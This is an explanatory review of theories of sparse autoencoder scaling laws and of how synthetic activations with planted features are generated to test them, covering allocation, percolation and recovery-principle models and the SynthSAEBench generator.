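# Testing sparse autoencoder scaling theories on synthetic activations with known features

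## What is an SAE scaling law, and why test theories of it on invented data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts a person might be able to interpret. Larger SAEs rebuild the activity from these parts more accurately, and an SAE scaling law is a formula for how fast the error falls with size. Over the range researchers have measured, the formula is roughly a power law, meaning that each doubling of the SAE's size removes about the same fraction of the error that a larger SAE could still remove.

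The main theories attribute this power law to the features that make up a model's activations, in particular how often different features occur and what shape they have. Nobody can look up either in a real language model, so researchers generate artificial activations from features they choose, train SAEs on these activations, and check whether the theories predict the results.

### Activations, features and superposition

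A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a token is a long list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. Most SAE work uses activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. These vectors have 768 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

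A single entry of the vector rarely means much. Nothing in the residual stream singles out the coordinate axes, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, so a concept can lie along any direction at all. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept has its own direction and that the activation x is a weighted sum of them:

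x ≈ z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_M a_M

Here a_i is the direction of feature i, z_i is how strongly that feature is present, and M is the number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The features present would include tennis, the two players, a championship match and England. Almost every other z_i would be zero, which is what "sparse" means.

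A model can presumably use far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so if a model stores more than d features, their directions must overlap. This overlap, called superposition, causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. The interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Results from compressed sensing show that one can then recover the z_i from the sum, provided the directions are reasonably spread out.

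Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. There is also good evidence that the values of some features form a curve or surface in several dimensions, called a feature manifold, rather than lying along a single direction.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its hidden units are the latents, and the number of latents is its width, N, typically several times d or much more. The SAE first encodes the activation and then decodes it:

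z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

In the encoding step, each latent scores how well the activation matches its pattern of weights, and the function σ turns weak scores into zeros. In the decoding step, the SAE multiplies each remaining score by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds the results. The b terms are constant offsets. The output x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, and the SAE's L0 is the average number of latents with a nonzero score.

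In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the latents' values, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Without a sparsity constraint, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input through dense, uninformative mixtures of latents. Researchers hope that the columns of W_dec end up pointing along the model's own feature directions, but neither term measures this. A match with the true features is at best a by-product of reconstructing activations from few parts, which is much of the reason for interest in synthetic data, where the true features are known.

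The common variants differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU SAEs set negative scores to zero and rely on the penalty above, which has the side effect of shrinking every latent's value.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest scores for each activation and zero the rest, so they need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the same budget to a whole batch, which lets them, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) puts it, allocate more latents to complex samples and fewer to simple ones.
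- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and leave any score above it unchanged.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which can use any of these rules, must also reconstruct the activation from the first few latents alone, then from a larger set, and so on. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, this pushes common, general concepts into the earliest latents.

### The law that theorists set out to explain

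The standard measurement comes from OpenAI. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, work first released in 2024, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4's residual stream, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. They varied the width n and the number of active latents k, and trained each SAE until its loss stopped improving. They measured loss as squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation, so that 1 means the SAE has learned nothing useful. The losses followed

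L(n,k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the SAE widens, at a rate that depends on the exponent α(k). The second is a loss floor that extra width does not remove. The published coefficients give α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, which is about 0.18 at k = 50. The full formula is then roughly 1.68 n^(−0.18) + 0.19.

With an exponent of 0.18, loss falls slowly as latents are added. The formula gives a loss of about 0.48 for 16,384 latents and 0.39 for 131,072, including an irreducible 0.19 in each case. Doubling the number of latents removes 12% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 46 times as many latents. The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the dimension of the activations.

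The floor puzzled Gao and colleagues because a wide enough SAE can in principle reconstruct anything, but their fits were substantially worse without it. They guessed that activations contain components ranging from highly structured to nearly noise, and that widening the SAE reduces the error on the less structured ones more slowly. To test the extreme case, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. The loss fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. This minimal synthetic test indicates that the exponent depends heavily on what the data contain.

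*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found similar power laws for TopK SAEs trained on text embeddings of scientific abstracts (vectors that summarise a whole text). The exponents were between 0.12 and 0.18, again rising with k. They agree less closely with the GPT-4 results than they appear to, because they come from a power law fitted with no floor. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that if there is a floor, leaving it out makes the fitted exponent too small. It also notes that the OpenAI team fitted its law at a single layer, and finds that the exponent varies from layer to layer.

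The symbol α has two meanings here. In the OpenAI law, α(k) is a measured slope. In the simplest theory of SAE scaling, α is the tail exponent of the data. If the i-th most frequent feature fires with probability proportional to i^(−s), then α = s − 1, and the theory predicts that loss should fall as N^(−α). The measured 0.18 equals the tail exponent only if the theory is right, so inferring s = 1.18 for GPT-4 assumes the theory being tested. The measured slope also changes with k, from about 0.16 at k = 32 to 0.22 at k = 128. The frequencies of GPT-4's features cannot depend on k, which a researcher chooses for the SAE, so at most one of these slopes could be the tail exponent.

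### Why a language model cannot settle the matter

At least two quite different explanations lead to the same curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes both. In the first, each feature needs a single latent, and a wider SAE learns increasingly rare features, each of which reduces the loss by less than the last. In the second, some common features are manifolds, and a wider SAE covers them with smaller patches, using one latent per patch. This is called tiling, and it can also lower the loss as a power of width.

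The difference matters to SAE users. A larger SAE learns new features if the first explanation is true, but if the second is true, it mostly learns finer descriptions of features the smaller SAE already had. We can't tell which explanation is true from the loss curve alone.

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how often the model's true features occur and what shape they have, and Michaud and colleagues say they know neither. One could estimate the frequencies by counting how often each latent fires in a trained SAE, but the counts match only if latents and features correspond one to one, which is part of the dispute. Michaud and colleagues also consider borrowing an exponent from language model scaling laws, on the highly speculative idea that SAE and language model scaling reflect the same distribution of features. Published values of that exponent are 0.07 and 0.34, and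 the measured 0.18 falls between them, so the comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Even the number of features is unknown. Peng and colleagues add that the features an SAE learns depend on its training data, and that there is no direct way to confirm that a finished SAE found the right ones. They therefore derive consequences that can be checked without knowing the true features, for example that features found by a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, and look for these in real embedding models. This is a sensible strategy that produces real evidence, but two SAEs that agree may share a mistake.

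### How a synthetic test works

With invented data the answer key exists, because the experimenter wrote it. The procedure has four steps.

1. Plant the features. The experimenter chooses a number of directions or shapes in a space of d dimensions, gives each a firing probability and a typical strength, and builds every sample by adding up whichever features fire. The record of what fired is kept.
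2. Derive a prediction. Suppose the planted features are discrete (each one a single direction, either on or off) and their probabilities fall as i^(−1.5). The tail exponent is then 0.5. The simplest theory predicts that loss falls as N^(−0.5), and that an SAE with 1,000 latents holds the 1,000 most frequent features.
3. Train SAEs at several widths on the same kind of sample, changing as little else as possible.
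4. Compare. One comparison is between the predicted exponent and the slope of the measured losses on logarithmic axes. The other is between the predicted list of features and the list that the SAE actually recovered.

Loss is easy to measure, but the first comparison is not enough on its own, because an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave its SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka versions captured 67% to 73% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the planted features. The second comparison requires planted features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that the true quality of an SAE can be computed only on synthetic models.

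Invented data also let an experimenter change one property at a time. In Gemma 2, for instance, the dimension and curvature of the activations are strongly correlated across layers, so it is hard to tell which affects the scaling. To separate their effects, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 synthetic manifolds in which the two vary independently.

A failure on synthetic data is stronger evidence than a success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their synthetic benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a language model. Similarly, if a prediction fails on planted features that fit the theory's own description, the theory is wrong about how SAEs behave, and it is unlikely to do better on real activations. A successful prediction shows that the proposed mechanism can produce a power law, but not whether language models contain anything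 like the planted features. Nobody knows how many features to plant, or how much they should overlap and occur together.

### Simulating the equations and training real SAEs

Papers on SAE scaling use the word "simulation" for work that involves no SAE. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, an SAE divides its N latents among features to minimize the sum of p_i L_i(n_i), where p_i is the probability that feature i fires and L_i(n_i) is the loss on that feature when it has n_i latents. A computer can solve this directly. In one run, the most frequent feature was a manifold, all the others were discrete, and the probabilities fell as i^(−1.5). When the manifold's loss declined slowly enough with extra latents, it took nearly all of them, and 100 million simulated latents covered only 3 million features.

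That number follows entirely from the equations. Such a calculation checks the algebra and covers widths and mixtures of features that would take a lot of compute to train or be hard to solve by hand. It cannot show that a real SAE would behave this way, because it assumes that each latent helps represent exactly one feature, that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, and that training finds the best division of latents among features. The paper acknowledges that the first two assumptions fail in practice. The second conflicts with superposition, because d dimensions can hold at most d perpendicular features, and people usually want an SAE because there are more features than that.

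Training actual SAEs on planted features tests these assumptions. In the same paper, Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from one artificial manifold at a time to measure the curve L_i(n_i), which their equations had taken as given. On hollow spheres of higher dimension, the loss kept falling slowly across thousands of latents, much as the worrying scenario requires. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which they consider more realistic, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. The simulation could not have shown this, because the shape of the curve was one of its inputs. However, each of these SAEs was trained on only one feature. The theory's central claim is that features compete for a limited supply of latents, and testing this requires training SAEs on many planted features at once.

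## What loss exponents and feature sets do the theories predict?

The simplest theory of SAE scaling, in which each feature needs a single latent, began as an explanation of why language models improve with size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network either has each piece or lacks it, it learns the most frequently used pieces first, and the frequencies of use follow a power law. A larger network has room for more pieces, but each new one is rarer than the last and so helps less.

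They showed that this can happen with a toy task made of 500 subtasks, where the frequency of the i-th most common subtask was proportional to i^(−1.4). Small networks learned only the common subtasks, and larger networks also learned rarer ones, roughly in order of frequency. Networks learned each subtask abruptly at some size, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly with size, as a power law.

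### One latent per feature

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath apply the argument to SAEs by replacing quanta with features. Suppose that feature i is a single direction, present with strength 1 in a fraction p_i of samples and absent from the rest, and that p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)). Whenever the feature is present, an SAE with no latent for it has a loss of 1. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly, which leaves only the sparsity penalty λ, assumed to be less than 1, and a second latent does not reduce the loss further.

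A latent assigned to feature i therefore lowers the average loss by p_i(1 − λ). The best SAE gives one latent to each of the N most frequent features, so the discovery count is D(N) = N, and the average loss is

loss(N) = λ Σ_i p_i + (1 − λ) Σ_{i>N} p_i

The first term is a floor. The second is the total frequency of the features left out, and replacing the sum with an integral gives its size:

Σ_{i>N} i^(−(1+α)) ≈ ∫_N^∞ x^(−(1+α)) dx = N^(−α)/α

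So the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). If α is 0.5, doubling the number of latents cuts this loss by 29%, and quadrupling it cuts the loss in half. The floor here consists entirely of sparsity penalty, so it can't be the floor that Gao and colleagues measured, because the loss for their TopK SAEs was squared error with no penalty.

The sum converges only if α is positive, meaning that s is greater than 1. It also runs over an endless list of features, whereas an experimenter plants a finite number, M. The omitted features then contribute (N^(−α) − M^(−α))/α, and on logarithmic axes the curve has a slope of

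α / (1 − (N/M)^α)

With α = 0.5, the slope is 0.56 when there is one SAE latent for every hundred planted features, 0.73 when there is one for every ten, and 1.0 when there is one for every four. The theory therefore predicts a slope steeper than α for widths close to M, and a test of the simple exponent needs far more planted features than latents.

If features differ in strength, leaving one out raises the loss by its frequency times its mean squared strength, so the SAE should rank features by that product and not by frequency alone. Rare features also need long training. In the quantization model, the time needed to learn a piece is inversely proportional to its frequency. If SAEs behave the same way, the training needed to reach the N-th feature grows as N^(1+α), or 2.8 times for each doubling of the width when α is 0.5. Stopping wide SAEs too early would therefore flatten the curve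 of loss against width for reasons unrelated to the features.

### Dividing latents among manifolds

Unlike in the discrete case, where a second latent for the same feature adds nothing, extra latents on a feature manifold can make the tiling finer. There is therefore a tradeoff between using the next latent for a new, rare feature and using it to refine a common one.

Michaud and colleagues' assumptions about latents and subspaces let them state this problem exactly. If each latent fires only for its own feature, the sparsity penalty, which is a sum over latents, splits into a separate term for each feature. If each latent's direction also lies within its feature's subspace, and the subspaces are perpendicular, the squared error splits in the same way by Pythagoras' theorem. The quantization model avoided this issue by assuming that each sample depends on at most one quantum, but activations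 contain many features at once.

If L_i(n_i) is the lowest loss the SAE can reach on feature i with n_i latents, the task is to

minimise Σ p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ n_i = N

To solve this by hand, Michaud and colleagues give every feature the same curve, L(n) = n^(−β), and allow fractions of a latent. At the best division, an extra latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, or else moving one would lower the loss. Its worth on feature i is β p_i n_i^(−(1+β)). Setting this equal to a constant μ, the Lagrange multiplier, gives

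n_i = (β p_i / μ)^(1/(1+β)) ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−r), where r = (1+α)/(1+β)

Common features receive more latents than rare ones, and beyond some rank a feature's share falls below one latent. Under the theory, features up to that rank count as discovered. The effect of increasing the SAE's size depends on whether the sum of i^(−r) over all features is finite.

If α is less than β, then r is less than 1 and the sum grows without limit. Adding latents to the common features soon reduces the loss very little, so their share of the latents shrinks towards zero and most new latents go to the tail. The discovery count is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^(−α), as in the discrete case. The constant of proportionality is (β − α)/(1 + β). For α = 0.5 and β = 1 it is a quarter, so even in this favourable regime the SAE has four latents for every feature it discovers.

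If β is less than α, then r is greater than 1 and the sum is finite. Now the most frequent feature keeps a fixed share of the latents however wide the SAE becomes. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that share is about 30%. The loss falls as N^(−β), and

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

which is N^0.73 in this example. An SAE ten times as wide discovers only 5.4 times as many features, and the fraction of latents that discover something new tends to zero. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. The features that remain undiscovered hardly show up in the loss, because their contribution falls as N^(−0.37) while the total falls as N^(−0.1).

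In both regimes the loss exponent is the smaller of α and β. A measured exponent of 0.2 could therefore come from α = 0.2 and a larger β, with the number of features the SAE finds growing in proportion to its width. It could also come from β = 0.2 and a larger α, with the number of features growing more slowly than the width.

The exponents are more reliable than the constants. Under L(n) = n^(−β), a feature with one latent has a loss of 1, the same as with none, so an exact solution would give each feature either no latents or at least two or three. This reduces D(N) by a constant factor but doesn't change the powers of N.

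### The percolation model behind the calculation

The algebra comes from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which applies it to neural networks in general and also tries to explain the origin of the power law. Brill imagines all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right output for both. Writing a sonnet and choosing a chess move require different behaviour from a language model, so points from these two contexts would not be linked. Linked points form clusters, and a network that learns the function for one part of a cluster can generalise to the rest.

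A general-purpose learner's input format has little to do with the structure of the world the input describes, so Brill treats the links as random, each present with probability p. Percolation theory, which physicists use to study randomly connected systems, describes the resulting clusters. All clusters are finite when p is below a critical value, and above that value one giant cluster takes up much of the grid.

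At the critical value, cluster sizes follow a power law. On a grid with six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size S falls as S^(−5/2), and the chance that a random point belongs to a cluster of size S or larger is S^(−1/2). The size of the k-th largest cluster is therefore proportional to k^(−2). Learning a cluster's function lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the cluster's size, so 1 + α = 2 and α = 1.

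Percolation theory also gives a counterpart of β. Clusters are fractals with an intrinsic dimension of 4, and the error in approximating a smooth function on a cluster falls as n^(−c/4), where n is the capacity devoted to that cluster. The constant c depends on the type of network and is generally 4 for ReLU networks. The exponent c/4 is then 1, the same as α, which puts these networks on the border between the two regimes.

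Above the critical value, the giant cluster dominates and the problem becomes approximating a single manifold. Zaher and colleagues similarly treat a layer's activations as lying on one curved manifold, whose intrinsic dimension varies across layers. They argue that no sparse linear dictionary, such as an SAE's, can fit this manifold equally well everywhere. On this view, the scaling exponent depends on the layer's geometry, and feature frequencies alone would not be enough to predict it.

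Michaud and colleagues adapt Brill's model to SAEs by replacing clusters with features and units of capacity with latents. They keep the algebra but not the percolation, which leaves α and β free. This is appropriate because Brill's values describe inputs and the functions defined on them, and the argument doesn't show that the features in a network's activations have the same frequencies. Brill therefore gives a reason to expect power laws in data, but no value of α to use in a synthetic test.

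Brill tested the allocation rule on 316 simulated clusters, using a form of nearest-neighbour regression for which c is 2. In this test, the counterpart of β was 0.5, below α. Brill tried 2,000 random ways of dividing 500 units of capacity among the clusters, and the lowest losses came from divisions close to the predicted one. The overall loss also followed the predicted curve across 50 random seeds, but for those curves the program imposed the predicted division instead of learning it. The results support the claim that this division is optimal, but they don't show that an SAE would find it by gradient descent.

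Brill also works out the borderline case where α and β are equal. The number of clusters learned is then about N/ln(N/ln N), or roughly 9% of N when N is a million. The loss includes a logarithmic factor whose effect on the slope fades very slowly as N grows. If both exponents are 0.5, Brill's formula gives a slope of 0.34 at about 7,000 units of capacity and only 0.39 at a million. If the algebra holds for SAEs, an experiment with α close to β should measure an exponent below both, and this would not count against the theory.

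### One manifold among discrete features

Real features presumably don't all share one loss curve. The simulation in which 100 million latents covered only 3 million features relaxes that assumption in the simplest way, by giving the curve L(n) = n^(−β) to the most frequent feature alone. One can check the result by hand. With n latents on the manifold, the next one there is worth β n^(−(1+β)), in units of the manifold's frequency. Spent on discrete feature i, it is worth i^(−(1+α)). The SAE should stop adding discrete features when the two are equal:

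β n^(−(1+β)) = i^(−(1+α)), so i = (n^(1+β)/β)^(1/(1+α))

With α = 0.5, as in the simulation, and n and i adding up to 100 million, a β of 0.1 gives 3.3 million features. A β of 0.05, close to the slope that Michaud and colleagues measured on some hollow spheres, gives 2.9 million. Both round to the published figure. About 2.9 million is the lowest count that any β can produce at this width, because when the manifold's curve is even flatter, extra latents on it barely reduce the loss.

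The same equation shows how the problem depends on width. For α = 0.5, the table gives the discovery count divided by the number of latents.

| β | 10,000 latents | 1 million latents | 100 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 11% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 43% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 91% | 97% | 99% |

In the first three rows β is less than α, so the share tends to zero as width grows, but it can fall very slowly. At 10,000 latents, a typical size for a synthetic experiment, an SAE in the worst of these cases still discovers about 3,000 features. A share of 50% at a single width could occur in either regime, so an experimenter has to measure the share at several widths to tell them apart.

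The loss curve is even less informative. For β = 0.1, the manifold accounts for more than 90% of the reducible loss at 10,000 latents and nearly all of it at 100 million. Between 10,000 and a million latents, the slope is about 0.12. A single common manifold is therefore enough to make someone who assumed all the features were discrete conclude that α is 0.12, when the frequencies were generated with α = 0.5.

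### The recovery principle

The analysis so far has assumed that each latent belongs to one feature. Peng and colleagues try to prove this. According to their recovery principle, SAEs trained with suitable sparsity recover the k most frequent features, where k grows with the SAE's size.

Peng and colleagues argue that an efficient dictionary tends towards separate features, because a combined latent needs a second one to correct it when only one of its features is present. For example, a small SAE might save space by using one latent for a tree and the pavement beside it if the two often occur together. Representing the tree alone would then take that latent plus another to cancel the pavement.

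The theorem supposes that an activation is a sum of K features out of M, and it requires the following:

- The feature directions are spread out enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels. Formally, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where the columns of A are the directions. They may overlap, so M can exceed the dimension d.
- The SAE's own directions satisfy the same condition, it uses at most K latents per sample, and its squared error is within a constant factor of the best that any such dictionary could achieve.
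- No feature is tied to another. Whenever one is present, each of the others has at least some fixed chance of being absent.
- Exactly K features are present in every sample, and their strengths vary freely, with a joint probability density that has upper and lower bounds.

Let T(N) = Σ_{i>N} p_i be the total frequency of all features after the N-th. Then the SAE recovers every feature for which

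p_i ≥ C · T(N)

where C depends on how close a match one demands but not on N or M. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the feature, and that some latent, with a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same samples.

The proof starts from the discrete solution, which keeps the N most frequent features and has an error of at most K · T(N). A near-optimal SAE cannot do much worse, and if its error is small enough, it must reconstruct most combinations of common features accurately. The hard step is to show that for each such combination, a single set of K latents spans almost the same subspace as the K features. In principle the SAE could cover that subspace with many different sets of latents, but the condition on directions prevents the best set from changing too quickly between nearby points. Finally, the accurately reconstructed combinations that contain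 feature i have only that feature in common, since every other feature is missing from at least one of them. The matching sets of latents therefore have exactly one latent in common, which is the match for feature i.

For power-law frequencies, T(N) is proportional to N^(−α), and the condition holds for roughly the first N^(α/(1+α)) features. (Peng and colleagues write this as m^(1−1/α), where m is the width and their α is the frequency-rank exponent s.) With α = 0.5, the number of guaranteed features grows as the cube root of the width, so an SAE needs eight times as many latents to double that number. The discrete theory predicts that all N latents find features, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem gives only a minimum.

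The theorem's lower bound is very weak at realistic sizes. Even if only two features are active per sample, the constants in the published proof make C larger than 10^24. With α = 0.5 and infinitely many features, an SAE would need more than 10^48 latents before the theorem covered even the most frequent feature. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and report simulated SAEs that recover far more than it guarantees. The theorem is best read as evidence that recovery should grow with width, and only experiments can show how much recovery to expect from an SAE small enough to train.

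The recovery principle assumes less about the SAE than the allocation argument does, but more about the features. It lets feature directions overlap, as superposition requires, and it derives the match between latents and features instead of assuming it. But it treats every feature as a single direction. Peng and colleagues suggest that apparent manifolds may consist of ordinary features whose activity is correlated, in which case some of the latents that tile a manifold could correspond to real features. The two approaches would then define features differently, and a synthetic test couldn't show which definition is right, because the experimenter chooses one when deciding what to plant.

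The theorem doesn't predict a loss exponent either. K · T(N) is an upper limit on the best possible loss, which therefore falls at least as fast as N^(−α), and a dictionary that exploits overlaps might do better. The theorem also compares the SAE with the best possible sparse code, but an SAE has to compute its latents with one linear layer and a simple cutoff. It is a further assumption that training gets within a constant factor of that optimum.

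### Parent and child features

Many concepts are nested, as when a text about dogs is also about pets. Nesting breaks the rule that no feature is tied to another, because a child feature never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for families of one parent and two children. Whenever a family is present, the parent fires with exactly one of its children, and each child has at least a fixed chance of being the one that fires. The SAE then recovers all three members of every family whose frequency is at least C times the total frequency of the families after the first N/3. The cutoff is N/3 because each family needs three latents.

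In this version, recovery concerns only when latents fire. Directions are no longer unique, because the SAE can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and compensate by raising the parent's value whenever the child is present. This changes neither the reconstruction nor the firing patterns. A synthetic experiment that scores nested features by direction alone could therefore record a failure where the theory predicts success.

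The theory also predicts that recovery of a parent feature falls at intermediate widths and then rises again as the SAE grows. Suppose a pet feature has the children dog and cat, and the three are strongly correlated. If the SAE has only one latent for them, that latent mixes all three directions and fires on every pet. With two latents, the best solution is one for pet-plus-dog and one for pet-plus-cat, so no latent fires on pets in general. With three, pet, dog and cat each get their own latent. The allocation theory does not predict this drop, because it assumes that a wider SAE recovers every feature that a narrower one does.

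## How are synthetic activations built, and how is recovery measured?

The theories' predictions depend on how often features fire, how much their directions overlap, and whether some features occur only with others. An experimenter controls all of this through the program that generates the data. For discrete features, each synthetic activation is the weighted sum that the linear representation hypothesis assumes, plus an offset b:

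x = c_1 a_1 + c_2 a_2 + … + c_M a_M + b

Each planted direction a_i has length 1, and the strength c_i is zero when feature i does not fire. The offset is the same for every sample, and many generators leave it out. The experimenter chooses the directions once. For each new sample, the program selects which features fire and sets their strengths.

### Directions, firing and strength

The usual way to choose a direction in d dimensions is to draw d numbers from a normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length, which makes every direction equally likely. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random directions, the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions. Planting more features than dimensions produces superposition. A small test can avoid it by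 planting no more features than dimensions and making their directions exactly perpendicular.

The simplest generators activate each feature independently with probability p_i, so the average number of active features is the sum of the p_i. For a test of scaling, how p_i falls with rank is the important choice, because the tail exponent α is defined only if the frequencies follow a power law. If each feature is instead rarer than the last by a fixed factor, the frequencies fall exponentially and there is no single α to test.

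The choice of feature strengths affects the scores. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, one firing in ten has a strength below 0.1, and overlap with other active features can easily hide a signal that weak. An SAE that misses these firings reconstructs the activations almost as well but scores worse at detecting features.

### Where the recipe comes from

This way of making data comes from dictionary learning, which is older than SAEs. Dictionary learning is the problem of finding a set of directions such that every signal in a collection is a weighted sum of a few of them. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied when minimising the total size of the weights, or coefficients, picks out the true directions. They assumed a Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which each coefficient is zero with some fixed probability and is otherwise drawn from a normal distribution.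 For K directions that form a basis and are spread out enough, they showed that about K log K samples typically suffice to make the true directions a local minimum.

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) uses a more general version that allows other distributions in place of the normal one. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (2015) defends the model as a reasonable first choice, since the coin controls sparsity and the normal draw gives plausible variation in size. In *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, Wang, Wu and Yu (2019) call such models "quite restrictive" and see little hope that they hold for any real data. The recovery results in these papers are for dictionaries with exactly as many directions as dimensions, so they involve no superposition.

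Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced superposition to this line of work. It trained small ReLU networks on sparse synthetic inputs and found that they could represent more features than they had dimensions. The experimenters chose the features, but the networks learned which directions represented them.

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested whether an SAE could find feature directions they had chosen themselves. They generated activations from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with 5 active on average and strengths uniform between 0 and 1. To set the firing probabilities, they drew a vector from a correlated normal distribution, converted each entry to a number between 0 and 1, and multiplied it by a factor that decayed exponentially with the feature's index. They then rescaled the results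 to keep the average number of active features at 5.

Features with correlated probabilities fire together only if the program draws a new probability vector for each sample. If it draws the vector once and keeps it, two features may both be common, but seeing one in a sample doesn't help predict whether the other is there.

A ReLU SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty recovered the planted directions. This slightly surprised Sharkey and colleagues, who had thought the SAE might reconstruct the data well without finding them, as it did when the penalty was too weak. Penalty strengths spanning almost a factor of ten worked, and SAEs with one to eight times as many latents as planted features recovered nearly all of the features. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reproduced the toy result and released code, whereas Sharkey and colleagues had not been able to share theirs.

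Later generators used the same recipe with different settings. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, divided 512 features into 12 groups so that members of a group would fire together. They describe three features firing from one active group, but they report 36 active features per sample, which would fit three from every group. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used much heavier superposition, with 32 features per dimension instead of two.

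| Generator | Features | Dimensions | Active per sample | Firing probabilities | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 5 | exponential decay | uniform, 0 to 1 |
| Marks and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 36 | exponential decay | uniform, 0 to 1 |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | all equal, or log-uniform | log-normal |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | power law, s = 0.5 | normal, negatives set to 0 |

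The log-uniform option in *Sanity Checks* imitates the long tail of rare latents in real SAEs, with probabilities from about 6% down to 0.0003%. Log-uniform draws spread the logarithms of the probabilities evenly, so the frequencies of the sorted features halve about every 224 ranks instead of following a power law. Only the last generator in the table uses the kind of frequency law that the scaling theories assume.

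### The SynthSAEBench model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to combine superposition, correlation and nesting at a scale closer to real SAE training. Its standard version places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions start random, and 100 steps of gradient descent push them slightly apart.

To make features fire together, the generator gives each one a normally distributed score g_i, and the feature fires if its score exceeds a threshold:

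τ_i = Φ^(−1)(1 − p_i)

Φ^(−1) is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so a standard normal score passes this threshold with probability p_i. Correlating the scores of two features changes how often they fire together without changing how often each fires.

There are 134 million pairs among 16,384 features, too many correlations to handle one by one. The generator therefore builds every score from 25 shared random factors and a private one:

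g_i = F_i1 ε_1 + … + F_i25 ε_25 + √δ_i η_i

Within a sample, all features share the same ε values, while η_i is specific to feature i. The loadings F_ik are fixed random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, and δ_i is set to keep each score's variance at 1. The shared factors then account for about a quarter of a score's variance, and the correlation between two features' scores is typically around ±0.05. Even correlations this small matter for rare features, because two features that each fire on 1% of samples would fire together about 40% more often at a correlation of 0.05 than if they were independent.

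Nesting comes next. The generator arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each root has four children, each child has four of its own, and there is one more level below that. The remaining 5,504 features, the rarest, belong to no tree. Three rules apply within a tree:

1. A child whose parent is inactive has its strength set to zero (parent gating).
2. If several children of the same parent would fire, the generator keeps one at random and switches off the rest (mutual exclusion).
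3. A surviving child's strength is multiplied by its parent's strength and divided by the parent's average strength, so an unusually strong "dog" comes with an unusually strong "golden retriever".

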